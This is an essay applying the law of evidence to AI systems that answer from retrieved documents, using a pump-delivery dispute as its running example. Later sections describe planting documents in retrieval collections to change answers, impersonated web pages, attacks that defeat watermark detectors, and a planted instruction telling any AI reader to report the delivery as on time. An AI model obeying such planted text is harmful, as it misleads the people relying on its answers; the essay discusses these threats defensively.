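# What the law of evidence can teach about grounding AI answers in documents

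## How courts and AI systems come to rely on documents

The law of evidence governs how parties prove facts in court. It determines which testimony, documents and objects a court may consider, and what a party has to show before the court can consider them. Much of it concerns documents, such as contracts, letters and ledgers. A person or a machine produced each document earlier and somewhere else, often for a purpose unrelated to the lawsuit. The people who decide the case did not see it being made, so they have to work out how far they can rely on it.

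Many AI systems now do a similar job. An assistant inside a company answers questions from the company's files. A research tool searches the web and attaches citations to its answers. This is usually called grounding, which means basing an AI answer on supplied or retrieved documents, usually with citations to show where each claim came from. Engineers have had only a few years to learn how grounded answers go wrong, while English and American courts have spent more than three centuries dealing with how documents mislead people. Some of what the courts worked out may be useful to engineers, though some of it almost certainly is not.

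Take a small commercial dispute. A manufacturer orders a pump under a contract that sets a delivery deadline. Someone in the purchasing department asks an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling other programs) whether the supplier delivered the pump in time. Four items bear on the answer:

- an email from the supplier with the words "delivered 3 March";
- the carrier's log of barcode scans, which the agent can fetch through a tool, and whose "delivered" entry carries the date 6 March;
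- a colleague's one-page summary of the contract, which gives the deadline as 28 February;
- the contract itself, which has the same date, with a later amendment that moved the deadline to 5 March.

An agent that relies on the summary will answer "late" whichever delivery date it accepts, and that answer may be right by accident. An agent that finds the amendment still has to decide whether to trust the email, which implies the pump arrived two days early, or the log, which implies it arrived a day late.

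### What happens to a document at trial

Suppose the manufacturer sues. The fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened. The party that offers a piece of evidence is its proponent, and the other side is its opponent. These roles can change with each piece of evidence, so the supplier would be the proponent of its own email and the manufacturer of the carrier's log.

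Relevance is the easiest requirement for the proponent to meet. Under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), which bind US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the outcome. Which facts matter depends on the legal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of a contract suit, in which the claimant must prove that a contract existed, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. If the pump's supplier admitted the contract and the late delivery, the parties would dispute only the loss.

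Some scholars express the first half of the definition in numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert, in which investigators find type A blood at a crime scene and the accused has type A blood. If the accused is guilty, the probability of finding type A is 1.0. If the accused is innocent, it is the share of possible suspects with type A, say 0.5. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 2:1. Evidence is relevant if the ratio is anything other than 1:1. If only a quarter of the suspects had type A blood, the ratio would be 4:1. The evidence would then be stronger but no more relevant, because the law treats evidence as either relevant or not.

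The supplier's email easily passes this test. A supplier who delivered on 3 March would probably write such an email, and one who delivered late might too, by mistake or out of self-interest. As long as the late supplier is less likely to write it, the email slightly raises the probability of delivery on 3 March.

The ratio does not account for all the evidence courts admit. Suppose both sides agree that the accused drove to a certain town, but the prosecution says he went to commit a murder and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both accounts equally well, so its ratio is 1:1, but a court would still admit the evidence. Critics conclude that relevance has more to do with explaining events than with arithmetic. Defenders of the ratio reply that it was only ever one of several tests, and that courts also admit facts that help the fact-finder follow the rest of the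 story.

A document must be relevant to be admitted as evidence, but for many items the proponent must also lay a foundation, a preliminary showing that the item meets the conditions for its use. The judge decides whether the showing is sufficient. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes two standards for this decision under the federal rules. For most conditions, the judge must find it more likely than not that the condition holds, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. For some, the proponent need only offer enough evidence for a reasonable fact-finder to reach that conclusion, whether or not the judge agrees.

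If the judge is satisfied and no other rule excludes the item, it is admissible, which means the fact-finder may consider it. The fact-finder then decides its weight, which is how much it counts. As *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* points out, a jury may hear an eyewitness whose testimony is admissible, decide that the witness is lying, and give the testimony no weight. Judges also exclude statements that any sensible person would want to know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian jurist who defended the exclusion of secondhand statements, conceded that a policeman or lawyer preparing a case would be negligent to ignore them. So a ruling that something is inadmissible is not a finding that it is false or worthless.

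Even judges confuse admissibility with weight. Furman reports that many courts had treated the requirements for expert testimony as matters of weight for the jury, when the judge should have decided them before the jury heard anything. The committee amended the expert rule in 2023 partly for that reason. In May 2026 it voted unanimously to seek public comment on a general amendment that would add the more-likely-than-not standard to the text of Rule 104, the rule on preliminary questions.

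The rules of evidence mostly take effect only when a party objects, which is important for the comparison with AI. Under Rule 103, a party who wants to complain later that the judge wrongly admitted something must normally have objected in time and stated the ground. The system depends on an opponent who has a copy of the document, a reason to challenge it, and a lawyer who knows which objection to make.

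### Where the rules came from

English judges built most of the older document rules case by case. *Evidence* (Miller, 2012) traces the rule on original documents to *Ford v. Hopkins*, decided in 1700. Under that rule, a party who wanted to prove what a document contained had to produce it or account for its absence. Geoffrey Gilbert, an English judge, made the preference for originals a general principle in a treatise that was circulating in manuscript by 1710. It was not published until 1754, long after his death, and according to Wythepedia's *The Law of Evidence* it influenced evidence law into the mid-nineteenth century.

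American federal courts had no single code of evidence until 1975. In U.S. Courts' *Objection! How the Federal Rules of Evidence Promote Fair Trials* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman recalls that a witness whom one federal district considered competent to testify might be barred in another, and that lawyers had to search through many cases for the applicable rule while the jury waited. The judiciary began to study a single code in the late 1950s, and the Supreme Court sent a draft to Congress in February 1973. Congress refused to let it take effect without express approval, amended it, and enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in January 1975, to apply from July of that year. The advisory committee has continued to produce amendments, about forty of them since 1993.

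Four practical problems account for most of the rules on documents. The most obvious is forgery, since somebody may have faked the supplier's email. Another is copying errors. For most of the period in which the rules developed, clerks copied documents by hand, and witnesses who described a document from memory were even less reliable. Small errors can have serious consequences in law, because "a slight variation of words may mean a great difference in rights", in the words of a court decision that Miller quotes.

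A harder problem arises when the person who made a statement never comes to court, because nobody can test the statement by questioning them. Stephen feared that this would leave everyone at the mercy of liars. The last problem is partisan selection. Parties choose what to offer, and a party can mislead a court with genuine documents by leaving out a page that hurts its case. Rule 106 therefore lets the other side insist that the missing part be introduced at the same time, if fairness calls for it. Historians disagree about whether judges made the rules because they distrusted untrained jurors, but the four problems would trouble any reader of documents, trained or not.

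### How an AI system answers from documents

The simplest grounded system answers one question in one pass. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the company's files into passages, perhaps a few hundred words each. It then computes an embedding for each passage, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an employee types "Was the pump delivered by the contract deadline?", the program computes an embedding for the question and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Many systems also use ordinary keyword search in this step, which is called retrieval.

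The software then copies the best few passages into the model's input, along with the question, some instructions and a label for each passage. The model generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the whole input and on what the model learned in training. In one common design, the instructions require the model to put a passage's label after each claim based on it, so the model generates the citations along with the rest of the answer. In another, a separate program matches the finished sentences to passages. Neither design guarantees that the cited passage supports the claim. A citation is misgrounded if it points to a real source that does not support the claim, such as a link to the amendment after "the deadline was 28 February".

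Retrieval is a little like a ruling on relevance, but a similarity score does not measure legal relevance. The amendment in the pump case might consist of one line: in clause 7, replace "28 February" with "5 March". It is plainly relevant under Rule 401 because it changes which date decides the case. But because it mentions neither pumps nor delivery, it may rank below a sales brochure about pumps in similarity to the employee's question, in which case it never reaches the model.

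In an agent, the model works in a loop. Instead of answering at once, it can generate a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. For the pump, this might be the name of the carrier's tracking service and a consignment number. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the response, called the tool result, to the model's input. The model then generates the next step, which may be a search for the contract, another call to the carrier, or the final answer. The model has access only to the text that the tool returned, not to the carrier's database itself. In a long task it may not even have that text, because many systems condense earlier steps to save space. By the fortieth step, the scan log may have been reduced to a sentence in the agent's own notes.

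In court, the parties collect documents and challenge each other's, the judge decides which to admit, and the fact-finder weighs those. In a basic AI system, a search program and a model select and weigh the documents, and nobody is assigned to challenge them. A forged email, a careless summary and a signed amendment all enter the same input as text, and no step rules any of them out unless a developer has added a filter. The closest equivalent to an objection is a user checking the citation, usually after the system has answered and perhaps after an agent has acted on the answer.

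### AI output as evidence is a separate question

Lawyers are also debating whether courts should admit the output of AI systems. In that debate the court is the reader and the AI output is the document, whereas in grounding the AI system is the reader. A ban on AI output in court would not determine how an agent should treat a carrier's log.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary released for comment a draft Rule 707, under which machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. Commentators disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve yet, and most thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, Furman reports, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It revised the draft to ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to call an expert to explain the system, and it planned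 to study both the draft and deepfakes further. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the project as close to being shelved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, though few cases are known.

The committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply to AI output, even though the output looks like hearsay, a statement made outside the present hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. It considered the rule's purpose and whether its remedy would work, rather than the surface resemblance. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the other side, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee therefore borrowed from the rule on experts, which deals with flawed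 methods that outsiders cannot easily detect, because that problem seemed closer to the real one.

### The test of correspondence

Applying ideas from courts to AI systems requires the same discipline as borrowing in the other direction. Under this test of correspondence, a rule of evidence offers a lesson about grounding if the AI failure has the same cause as the error the rule addressed, a designer or user has a usable equivalent of the court's remedy, and there is evidence that the failure occurs or that the remedy helps.

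The pump example shows why the cause of an error matters. Suppose the agent takes a deadline of 28 February from the colleague's summary. The colleague copied that date correctly from the contract, but nobody looked for a later amendment. The mistake resembles those the original-document rule exists to prevent, yet making the agent open the contract instead of the summary would only produce the same wrong date with a better-looking citation. The law has also paid attention to the causes of error. Miller notes that when photocopiers replaced copying by hand, American states began to accept duplicates made without manual transcription, even from parties who could not explain where the original was.

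A court's remedy can also fail in an AI system even when the problem has the same cause. An agent that refused every statement made outside the conversation would have to discard the email, the scan log and the summary, leaving it almost nothing to answer from. Some court remedies also depend on people's incentives. On one theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, excluding secondhand evidence pushes lawyers to find firsthand evidence. A retrieval program has no such incentive, so exclusion alone will not make it search for better evidence. A developer would have to build that search into the system as an explicit step.

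Courts' long use of these rules is weak evidence that they work. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that firm rules of exclusion may produce fewer mistakes overall than case-by-case judgment, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no strong empirical basis for this claim. Courts can hardly test it, because they cannot try the same case twice under different rules. AI developers can test a rule by giving an agent the same thousand delivery questions twice, first with a required search for amendments and then without one, and counting the wrong answers.

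## Whether a document is what it claims to be

The supplier's email about the pump has the supplier's name at the top, but anyone could have typed that name. A party that wants a court to treat the message as the supplier's has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the federal rules, as printed in the United States Code (2011 edition), requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. This is the lower of the two standards for a foundation, and the judge need not be convinced that the message is authentic. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on ESI Evidence & Admissibility, Second Edition* (2021), a guide to electronic evidence from a legal research institute, quotes *United States v. Safavian*, a 2006 ruling in which the court applied this standard to emails.

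In their notes, the drafters justified the low bar by citing complaints about the older common-law approach, which made parties spend time and money proving the origin of obviously genuine letters but did little to keep out forgeries.

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to show a document is what it claims to be. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the supplier's clerk saying "I sent this". Someone who knows the writer's handwriting can identify it, as long as they did not learn it for the lawsuit. An expert or the jury can also compare the writing with a specimen. An English statute of 1854 allowed such comparisons only if the judge had found the specimen genuine. The American drafters saw no reason to be so strict and applied the ordinary low standard to the specimen too.

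A document's distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances, can also authenticate it. A letter may mention facts that only its supposed author would know, or answer a letter that the court already accepts as genuine. Similar reasoning applies to telephone calls. A caller does not prove their identity by giving a name. But if a witness dialled the number the telephone company assigned to a business, and the conversation concerned that business, the court will accept that the witness reached the business.

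Some documents need no outside proof that they are genuine. Rule 902 lists these self-authenticating classes, which include public documents under seal, certified copies of public records, official publications, newspapers, trade labels and notarised documents. Most are unlikely to be forged. Forging a government seal is a crime and is easy to detect, and a company that copies a brand label risks heavy trademark penalties. A public document with a signature but no seal is easier to fake, so a second officer has to certify the signature. The opponent may still dispute the authenticity of any of these documents. Self-authentication also does not establish that the contents are true. The RCFP, an American press-freedom group, points out that the rule on newspapers establishes only that the paper published an article.

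These exemptions depend on how hard a particular kind of object is to forge. A retrieval program delivers text, and anyone can easily put a newspaper's name above a piece of text. An AI system that trusted anything labelled as a newspaper article would be applying the exemption where the reason for it doesn't hold.

### What the proponent has to prove

Rule 901 does not specify what the proponent must claim about an item. In *What Authentication Requires*, Johnson (2025) argues that most courts have misread the rule on this point. His main example is *People v. Walker*, a California murder case. Police found photographs on the defendant's phone that appeared to show him holding a nine-millimetre pistol. The killer had used a gun of about that calibre, but the police never recovered it.

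Under what Johnson calls the prescriptive reading, the prosecution would have to support every fact that the photographs' relevance depends on, including that one of the guns in them was the murder weapon, and it could not have done so. The descriptive reading requires the prosecution to support only what it claims about the photographs. It claimed that they came from Walker's phone, and the appeals court accepted them as such.

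The drafters' note favours the prescriptive reading, and Johnson thinks the note is wrong. Evidence can be relevant even when the fact it depends on is only possible. Most people do not own a nine-millimetre pistol, so a picture of Walker holding one makes it somewhat more likely that he was the killer, even if nobody can tell whether it was the one used in the killing. A judge who required proof of every underlying fact would exclude evidence that easily passes the test of relevance.

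Johnson concludes that authentication is about the reliability of the proponent's statement about the item, not the reliability of what is written in it. In *Zenith Radio v. Matsushita* (1980), American television makers offered diaries that they attributed to officers of Japanese competitors. The competitors wanted proof that the diaries described certain meetings accurately. Judge Edward Becker refused to require it, because a diary can be genuine but inaccurate. A West Virginia court said in 1995 that a letter may be authentic even if its contents are a "flagrant and intentional falsehood".

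If a party tries to avoid the requirement by claiming very little about an item, Johnson argues, the item may have so little value that the judge excludes it on other grounds. Johnson adds that a party that claims more later has to prove more. In *United States v. Samet* (2006), prosecutors introduced papers from a fraud ring's offices and then had a postal inspector attribute some of the handwriting to one defendant. The appeals court held that the attribution had to meet Rule 901 separately. Courts may also treat a party that offers a signed letter as vouching for the signature, unless the party disclaims it.

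This is a good answer for the judge, but jurors may take a modest claim to prove more than it does. Johnson himself quotes a warning from John Henry Wigmore, the leading American evidence scholar of the early twentieth century. If a witness to a theft has the stolen horse brought into the courtroom, the jury will tend to believe the rest of the story, including who took it. A working link next to an AI system's claim probably has much the same effect on a reader.

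The descriptive reading is also more useful for AI. An agent that has only found a message in a shared folder can report "an email in the purchasing folder, under the supplier's name", but it needs more evidence to report that the supplier wrote it.

### How courts came to accept web pages

American judges were at first suspicious of the whole web. In 1999 a seaman named Teddy St. Clair sued over injuries aboard a vessel and offered information from the Coast Guard's online database to show that the defendant owned the vessel. In *St. Clair v. Johnny's Oyster & Shrimp, Inc*, the judge, Kent (1999), called this "voodoo information" and denied the company's motion to dismiss only conditionally, to give St. Clair time to find proof on paper. Kent worried that hackers could alter any website. That was true, but it applied equally to a government database and a stranger's home page, so it didn't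 help distinguish between them.

By 2007 courts were treating electronic documents more like any others. In *Lorraine v. Markel*, Judge Paul Grimm rejected exhibits from both sides because nobody had sworn to them or authenticated them. He then set out the questions that anyone offering electronic evidence must answer. Is it relevant? Is it authentic? Is it hearsay, and if so does an exception apply? Is it an original or an acceptable substitute? Does the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value? An authentic document can therefore still be excluded on other grounds. The Sedona Conference counted nearly 1,600 later citations to the opinion.

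The most instructive case for AI is *United States v. Vayner* (2014). Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of emailing a forged birth certificate from an address that began with "azmadeuz". Only one witness, an admitted fraudster named Vladyslav Timku, directly connected him to the address. Late in the trial, prosecutors produced a page from VK, a Russian social network. The page showed Zhyltsou's name in another spelling, his photograph, two of his workplaces and the Skype name "Azmadeuz". The trial judge admitted the page, and the jury convicted Zhyltsou.

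The appeals court threw out the conviction. In *United States v. Zhyltsou*, Livingston (2014) accepted that the page contained information about Zhyltsou but found no evidence that he had created it. The agent who printed it had used VK only to view this page, and did not know whether the site checked its users' identities. Timku had worked at the same two places, so Zhyltsou was hardly the only person who knew the details on the page. Livingston compared the page to a flyer found in the street with Zhyltsou's Skype address on it, which no court would attribute to him without other evidence.

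The prosecution had in effect used both of Johnson's readings. It told the judge only that the page existed on the internet, but told the jury that it was Zhyltsou's "own Russian Facebook page". Only the second claim helped its case, and the prosecution had no support for it. Some state courts had called for stricter scrutiny of online evidence. Livingston doubted this was necessary, and the page failed the ordinary test anyway.

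### References that do not exist

Courts seldom encounter an exhibit that does not exist, because the party offering it has to hand it over. But a lawyer can cite an earlier case without producing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York attorney submitted a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned him. An AI answer can likewise link to a document that does not exist.

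In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often AI systems cite made-up web addresses. They took the answers of ten commercial systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, extracted every web address and tried to open it. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if it had an archived copy, meaning that a real page had gone offline, and as hallucinated if it had none.

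| System | Links | Dead | Of all links, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with simpler search. Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, accounts for that gap. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the simpler systems. Four OpenAI models with search had no stale links, so every dead link they gave was apparently invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models did not take the addresses from search results, though outsiders cannot confirm that.

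A second test used Gemini 2.5 Pro again, along with two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It covered 168,021 links in their answers to expert questions from 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in healthcare was 17.4%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates describe systems from 2024 and 2025.

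The study presents its rates of invention as lower bounds, partly because it left out pages that block automated visitors. But some of the rates could be too high, because the archive test would count a real page as invented if the page vanished before anyone archived it.

Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker, urlhealth, and gave it to three models to use while answering 435 questions. A model could check its links, replace the bad ones and check again. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate count in the same paper, GPT-5.1's rate of likely invented links was 1.8% after correction, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The checker could not classify between a tenth and a fifth of the final links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano,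 used the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

Unlike a forgery, an invented link is not meant to deceive, and there is no document to examine. In court, the proponent produces an item before anyone relies on it. Software can enforce the same order, and the experiment shows that this helps. But a working link proves only that a page exists. The page may have nothing to do with the claim, or it may belong to someone other than its apparent owner.

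### Impersonated and planted documents

A web page that imitates a bank or a health agency raises the same problem as the VK page. It can carry the right name, the right logo and many true facts, all copied from the institution's real site. Under the rule on distinctive characteristics, such facts are weak evidence that the page is genuine, because anyone could have known them. The rule's drafters also mentioned language patterns as a clue to authorship, but these are much less useful now that a language model can imitate an institution's style in seconds.

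The telephone rule suggests a better check. A page that turns up in search results under a bank's name is like an incoming caller who claims to be the bank. An agent that starts from an address the bank's customer already had, and follows links from there, is closer to the witness who dialled the listed number. This check requires the software to keep the full web address with each passage. If it passes on only the text and a title, the model has only the page's own claim about where it came from. The error has the same cause in AI systems as in the court cases, and the check is available, but the cases don't show how often AI systems are fooled by imitations.

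Someone can plant a document without imitating anyone, by adding a file to the collection a system searches and wording it so that the system retrieves it for certain questions and changes its answer. Courts often infer what a document is from where it was found. In *Burgess v. Premier* (1984), which Johnson cites, papers found in the defendant's warehouse needed no further authentication. Clerks likewise prove public records by showing that they came from the right office. The inference works because strangers cannot easily slip papers into a warehouse or a registry. It does not hold for a shared drive that hundreds of employees can edit, or for an index of the open web.

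A developer can restore some of its force by limiting who can add files and recording who added each one. The software can also store a hash of each file, a short string of characters computed from its contents, which changes if the file does. Since 2017 Rule 902(14) has let an expert authenticate a copy of electronic data by certifying that its hash matches that of the original. In a retrieval collection, a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since it arrived. It cannot reveal that the file was a plant from the start. (What an agent's tools returned, and who handled it afterwards, needs its own chain of custody.)

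### What signed records and watermarks prove

Some publishers and camera makers now attach proof of origin to the file itself. Under the main open standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a file carries a manifest, a record of where it came from and who edited it. The manifest includes a hash of the file and a digital signature. A program checks that the hash matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority it trusts. If both checks succeed, the holder of a particular signing key vouched for this exact file. A missing manifest proves very little because, as *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) points out, a screenshot is enough to remove it. The paper also notes that an insider who steals the key can sign anything.

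A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator builds into its output. For text, a common method makes the model slightly favour words from a secret list, and a detector counts how often they occur. A watermark indicates that a certain kind of generator produced the content, but it does not show whether a document is authentic, since the supplier's clerk may have used an AI assistant to write a genuine email. Watermarks can also be fragile. Published attacks have pushed detection rates below 50% for three leading methods of marking images.

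Detectors make mistakes, so a positive result has to be turned into a probability. Suppose a detector flags 99% of fake documents and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 1, or 99. If P is the probability that a document is fake before the test and L is the likelihood ratio, the probability after a positive result is:

L × P / (L × P + 1 − P)

When a detector flags 99% of fake documents and 1% of genuine ones, the chance that a flagged document is fake depends on the share of fakes in the collection. If half the documents are fake, the chance is 99%. If one in a hundred is fake, it is 50%, and if one in a thousand is fake, it is only 9%. In the last case, 100,000 documents would include 100 fakes, of which the detector would flag 99, and 99,900 genuine documents, of which it would flag 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged documents would be fake.

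The same arithmetic shows the effect of an attack on the detector. In the collection where half the documents are fake, a document that the original detector does not flag has a 1% chance of being fake. If forgers learn to get half their fakes past the detector, that chance rises to about 34%. A flag would still be strong evidence that a document is fake, but the lack of one would give much less assurance that it is genuine.

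Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that a court should admit an item under Rule 901 if the likelihood ratio in favour of authenticity is at least 10. The rule contains no such number, and a ratio alone is not enough to establish that an item is probably genuine. With a ratio of 10, an item is more likely genuine than not only if its probability of being genuine was above one in eleven before the evidence was considered. A document from the company's own mail server easily meets that condition, but an anonymous upload might not.

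### The supplier's email

At trial, the supplier would have little trouble authenticating its own email. The clerk who sent it could testify to having done so. If the clerk had left the company, the supplier could show that the message answered a query from the manufacturer and quoted the right order number. It could also offer a certified copy from its mail system.

An agent in the purchasing department can do much of this without a witness. It can check that the message belongs to a thread the manufacturer began and that the order number matches the contract. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages, so it can also check whether the message came through the supplier's domain. The agent should give almost no weight to the name at the top, and little to the order number if it also appears on paperwork outsiders have seen.

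If the checks succeed, the agent can report that the supplier gave 3 March as the delivery date, but not yet that the pump arrived that day. The clerk may have copied the planned date from a schedule, or the supplier may have wanted to look punctual. The carrier's log still records the delivery on 6 March.

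## Taking a document's word as true: the hearsay rule

If the supplier offers its email to prove that the pump arrived on 3 March, the manufacturer can object that the email is hearsay, even if nobody doubts that the supplier's clerk wrote it. The clerk may have been mistaken or lying, and is not in court to answer questions.

Rule 801(c) of the federal rules, as printed in the United States Code (2013 edition), defines hearsay as a statement that the declarant (the person who made it) "does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing" and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception covers it, but there are enough exceptions that a judge might well admit the email.

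### What counts as hearsay

Under this rule, a statement is a person's spoken or written assertion, or a gesture intended as one, such as pointing at a suspect in a lineup. In *Admissibility of Implied Assertions*, Marshall describes a case from the 1930s in which a woman whose throat had been cut nodded when someone asked whether the accused had done it. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, refused to admit evidence from the people who saw her nod.

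Pictures are harder to classify. In the 1980s the English Court of Appeal held that the hearsay rule did not cover a photofit, a portrait of a suspect that police assemble from a witness's description. The court compared the process to an imperfect camera. *Hearsay* (1990), an article in the Malaya Law Review, explains that critics replied that a witness can misremember or misdescribe a face, and that the hearsay rule exists to guard against those errors. A log that a scanner generates automatically raises different questions, because only a person can be a declarant, the maker of a statement.

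The declarant must also have made the statement somewhere other than the witness stand in the current proceedings. Even sworn testimony from an earlier trial can be hearsay, because an oath alone has never exempted a statement from the rule. Almost every email, web page and summary that an AI system retrieves would meet this part of the definition.

Whether a statement is hearsay also depends on the purpose for which a party offers it, so the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the manufacturer read the supplier's email, booked an installation crew for 4 March, and then had to pay the crew to wait because there was no pump to install. If the manufacturer offers the email to explain the booking, it is not hearsay, because the email explains the booking even if the date in it was wrong.

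### Four ways a statement can mislead

The drafters of the federal rules explained the problem with hearsay by citing a 1948 article on "hearsay dangers" by Edmund Morgan, an American evidence scholar. Anyone who judges testimony has to consider the witness's perception, memory and choice of words. *The Components of Credibility*, an Advisory Committee on Evidence memo from the drafting process, puts these as questions: did the witness really perceive the event, have later events changed the memory, and does the witness use words in their ordinary sense? Many writers list sincerity separately, though the drafters thought it was an aspect of the other three.

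In *Triangulating Hearsay*, Laurence Tribe (1974) arranged the four dangers on a triangle to show which inference each one can undermine. The lower left corner is the declarant's statement, the top corner is the declarant's belief, and the lower right corner is the fact that someone wants to prove. A reader who infers the fact from the statement has to go up one side and down the other. Ambiguity and insincerity can undermine the first step, from statement to belief, while faulty memory and perception can undermine the second, from belief to fact.

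For the supplier's email, the statement is "delivered 3 March", the apparent belief is that the pump reached the manufacturer that day, and the fact is the arrival itself. The clerk may have meant only that the supplier handed the pump to the carrier on 3 March, which would be an ambiguity. Or the clerk may have known that the pump was late and written the earlier date anyway. Even a clerk who sincerely believed the pump had arrived could have misread a schedule or remembered a different order.

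Tribe argues that information about a declarant's eyesight, honesty and use of language can change a reader's estimate of how often emails with the word "delivered" turn out to be right, because that frequency may depend on these things. He is answering a sceptic who thinks the reader needs only the frequency and can ignore the declarant's mind. The same argument applies to a language model. A model learns from patterns in text and may or may not represent the clerk's beliefs, but its answer will be less accurate if it ignores who wrote the email and how they knew.

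### Oath, demeanour and cross-examination

Anglo-American courts developed three conditions for testimony that were supposed to reduce these dangers. The witness swears an oath, appears in person before the fact-finder, and answers questions from the other side. The oath and the appearance mostly address insincerity. Witnesses may find it harder to lie if they feel the solemnity of the occasion or have to accuse someone sitting a few yards away. The fact-finder can also watch the witness's demeanour, which lawyers have traditionally thought gives valuable clues.

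Cross-examination can address all four dangers. A lawyer can ask the clerk what "delivered" meant and who told them about it. Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The drafters were more guarded, describing the faith in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope" and conceding that the oath was perhaps less effective than it used to be.

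They wrote that much evidence without these safeguards may be better than much of what witnesses say under oath, and that it would be folly to refuse imperfect evidence when there is nothing else. They considered abolishing the rule or letting judges weigh each hearsay statement individually, but rejected the second option because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. So they kept a general exclusion with a long list of exceptions, while acknowledging the criticism that this scheme poorly separates good hearsay from bad.

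An AI developer has much less reason to accept that trade-off. Lawyers need to predict rulings when they prepare for trial, but a purchasing agent can assess each statement individually, as long as it treats each one as something someone said.

### Words that matter whether or not they are true

The leading case on the purpose of a statement is the Privy Council's *Subramaniam v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1956). Subramaniam was charged with a firearms offence in Malaya and pleaded that terrorists had forced him to commit it. The law excused a person who acted out of a reasonable fear of instant death. The trial judge would not let him repeat the terrorists' threats, because they were statements by people who were not witnesses.

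The Privy Council allowed his appeal. It held that such evidence is not hearsay when its purpose is to establish "not the truth of the statement, but the fact that it was made". Subramaniam's fear could have been just as reasonable if the terrorists had been bluffing. Marshall turns this into a test, asking whether the statement would still help to prove the point if what it asserts were false. The drafters of the federal rules noted that, by the same reasoning, a car maker could use customers' letters of complaint to show why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise, without having to prove that the complaints were justified.

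Other words change people's legal position instead of reporting a fact. If a buyer writes "I accept your offer", that sentence helps make the contract, and nobody needs to ask whether it is true. The drafters' notes call such words verbal acts. A recording of a slander is similar because the claimant offers it to prove that the defendant spoke the words, and usually argues that they are false.

The amendment that replaced "28 February" with "5 March" is a verbal act. Once an agent has established that the amendment is genuine, that both parties agreed to it and that nothing later replaced it, the agent can take the new deadline directly from the text. The colleague's summary only reports a deadline, and the colleague may have got it wrong. A contract can also contain assertions alongside its verbal acts. If it states that the pump passed a factory test in January, the parties' signatures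 do not make that statement true.

Retrieved text can also contain instructions, such as an order that any AI system reading the file report the delivery as on time. An instruction is neither true nor false. It most resembles a verbal act, which takes effect only if the person behind it has the necessary power. A stranger cannot amend the pump contract by typing a new deadline into a shared folder. Whether a sentence in a document may direct an agent is also a question of authority, so the hearsay rule does not answer it.

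### What people imply without saying it

The most disputed cases concern beliefs that people reveal without stating them. *Wright v Doe dem. Sandford Tatham* (Exchequer Chamber, 1837) was a dispute over the estate of John Marsden, a Lancashire landowner who died in 1826. His will favoured Wright, a former servant who had become his steward. Marsden's heir, Admiral Tatham, argued that Marsden had never had the mental capacity to make a will. Tatham's witnesses said that Marsden could count only to a very small number and was afraid to walk past a turkey, and that villagers called him "Silly Jack".

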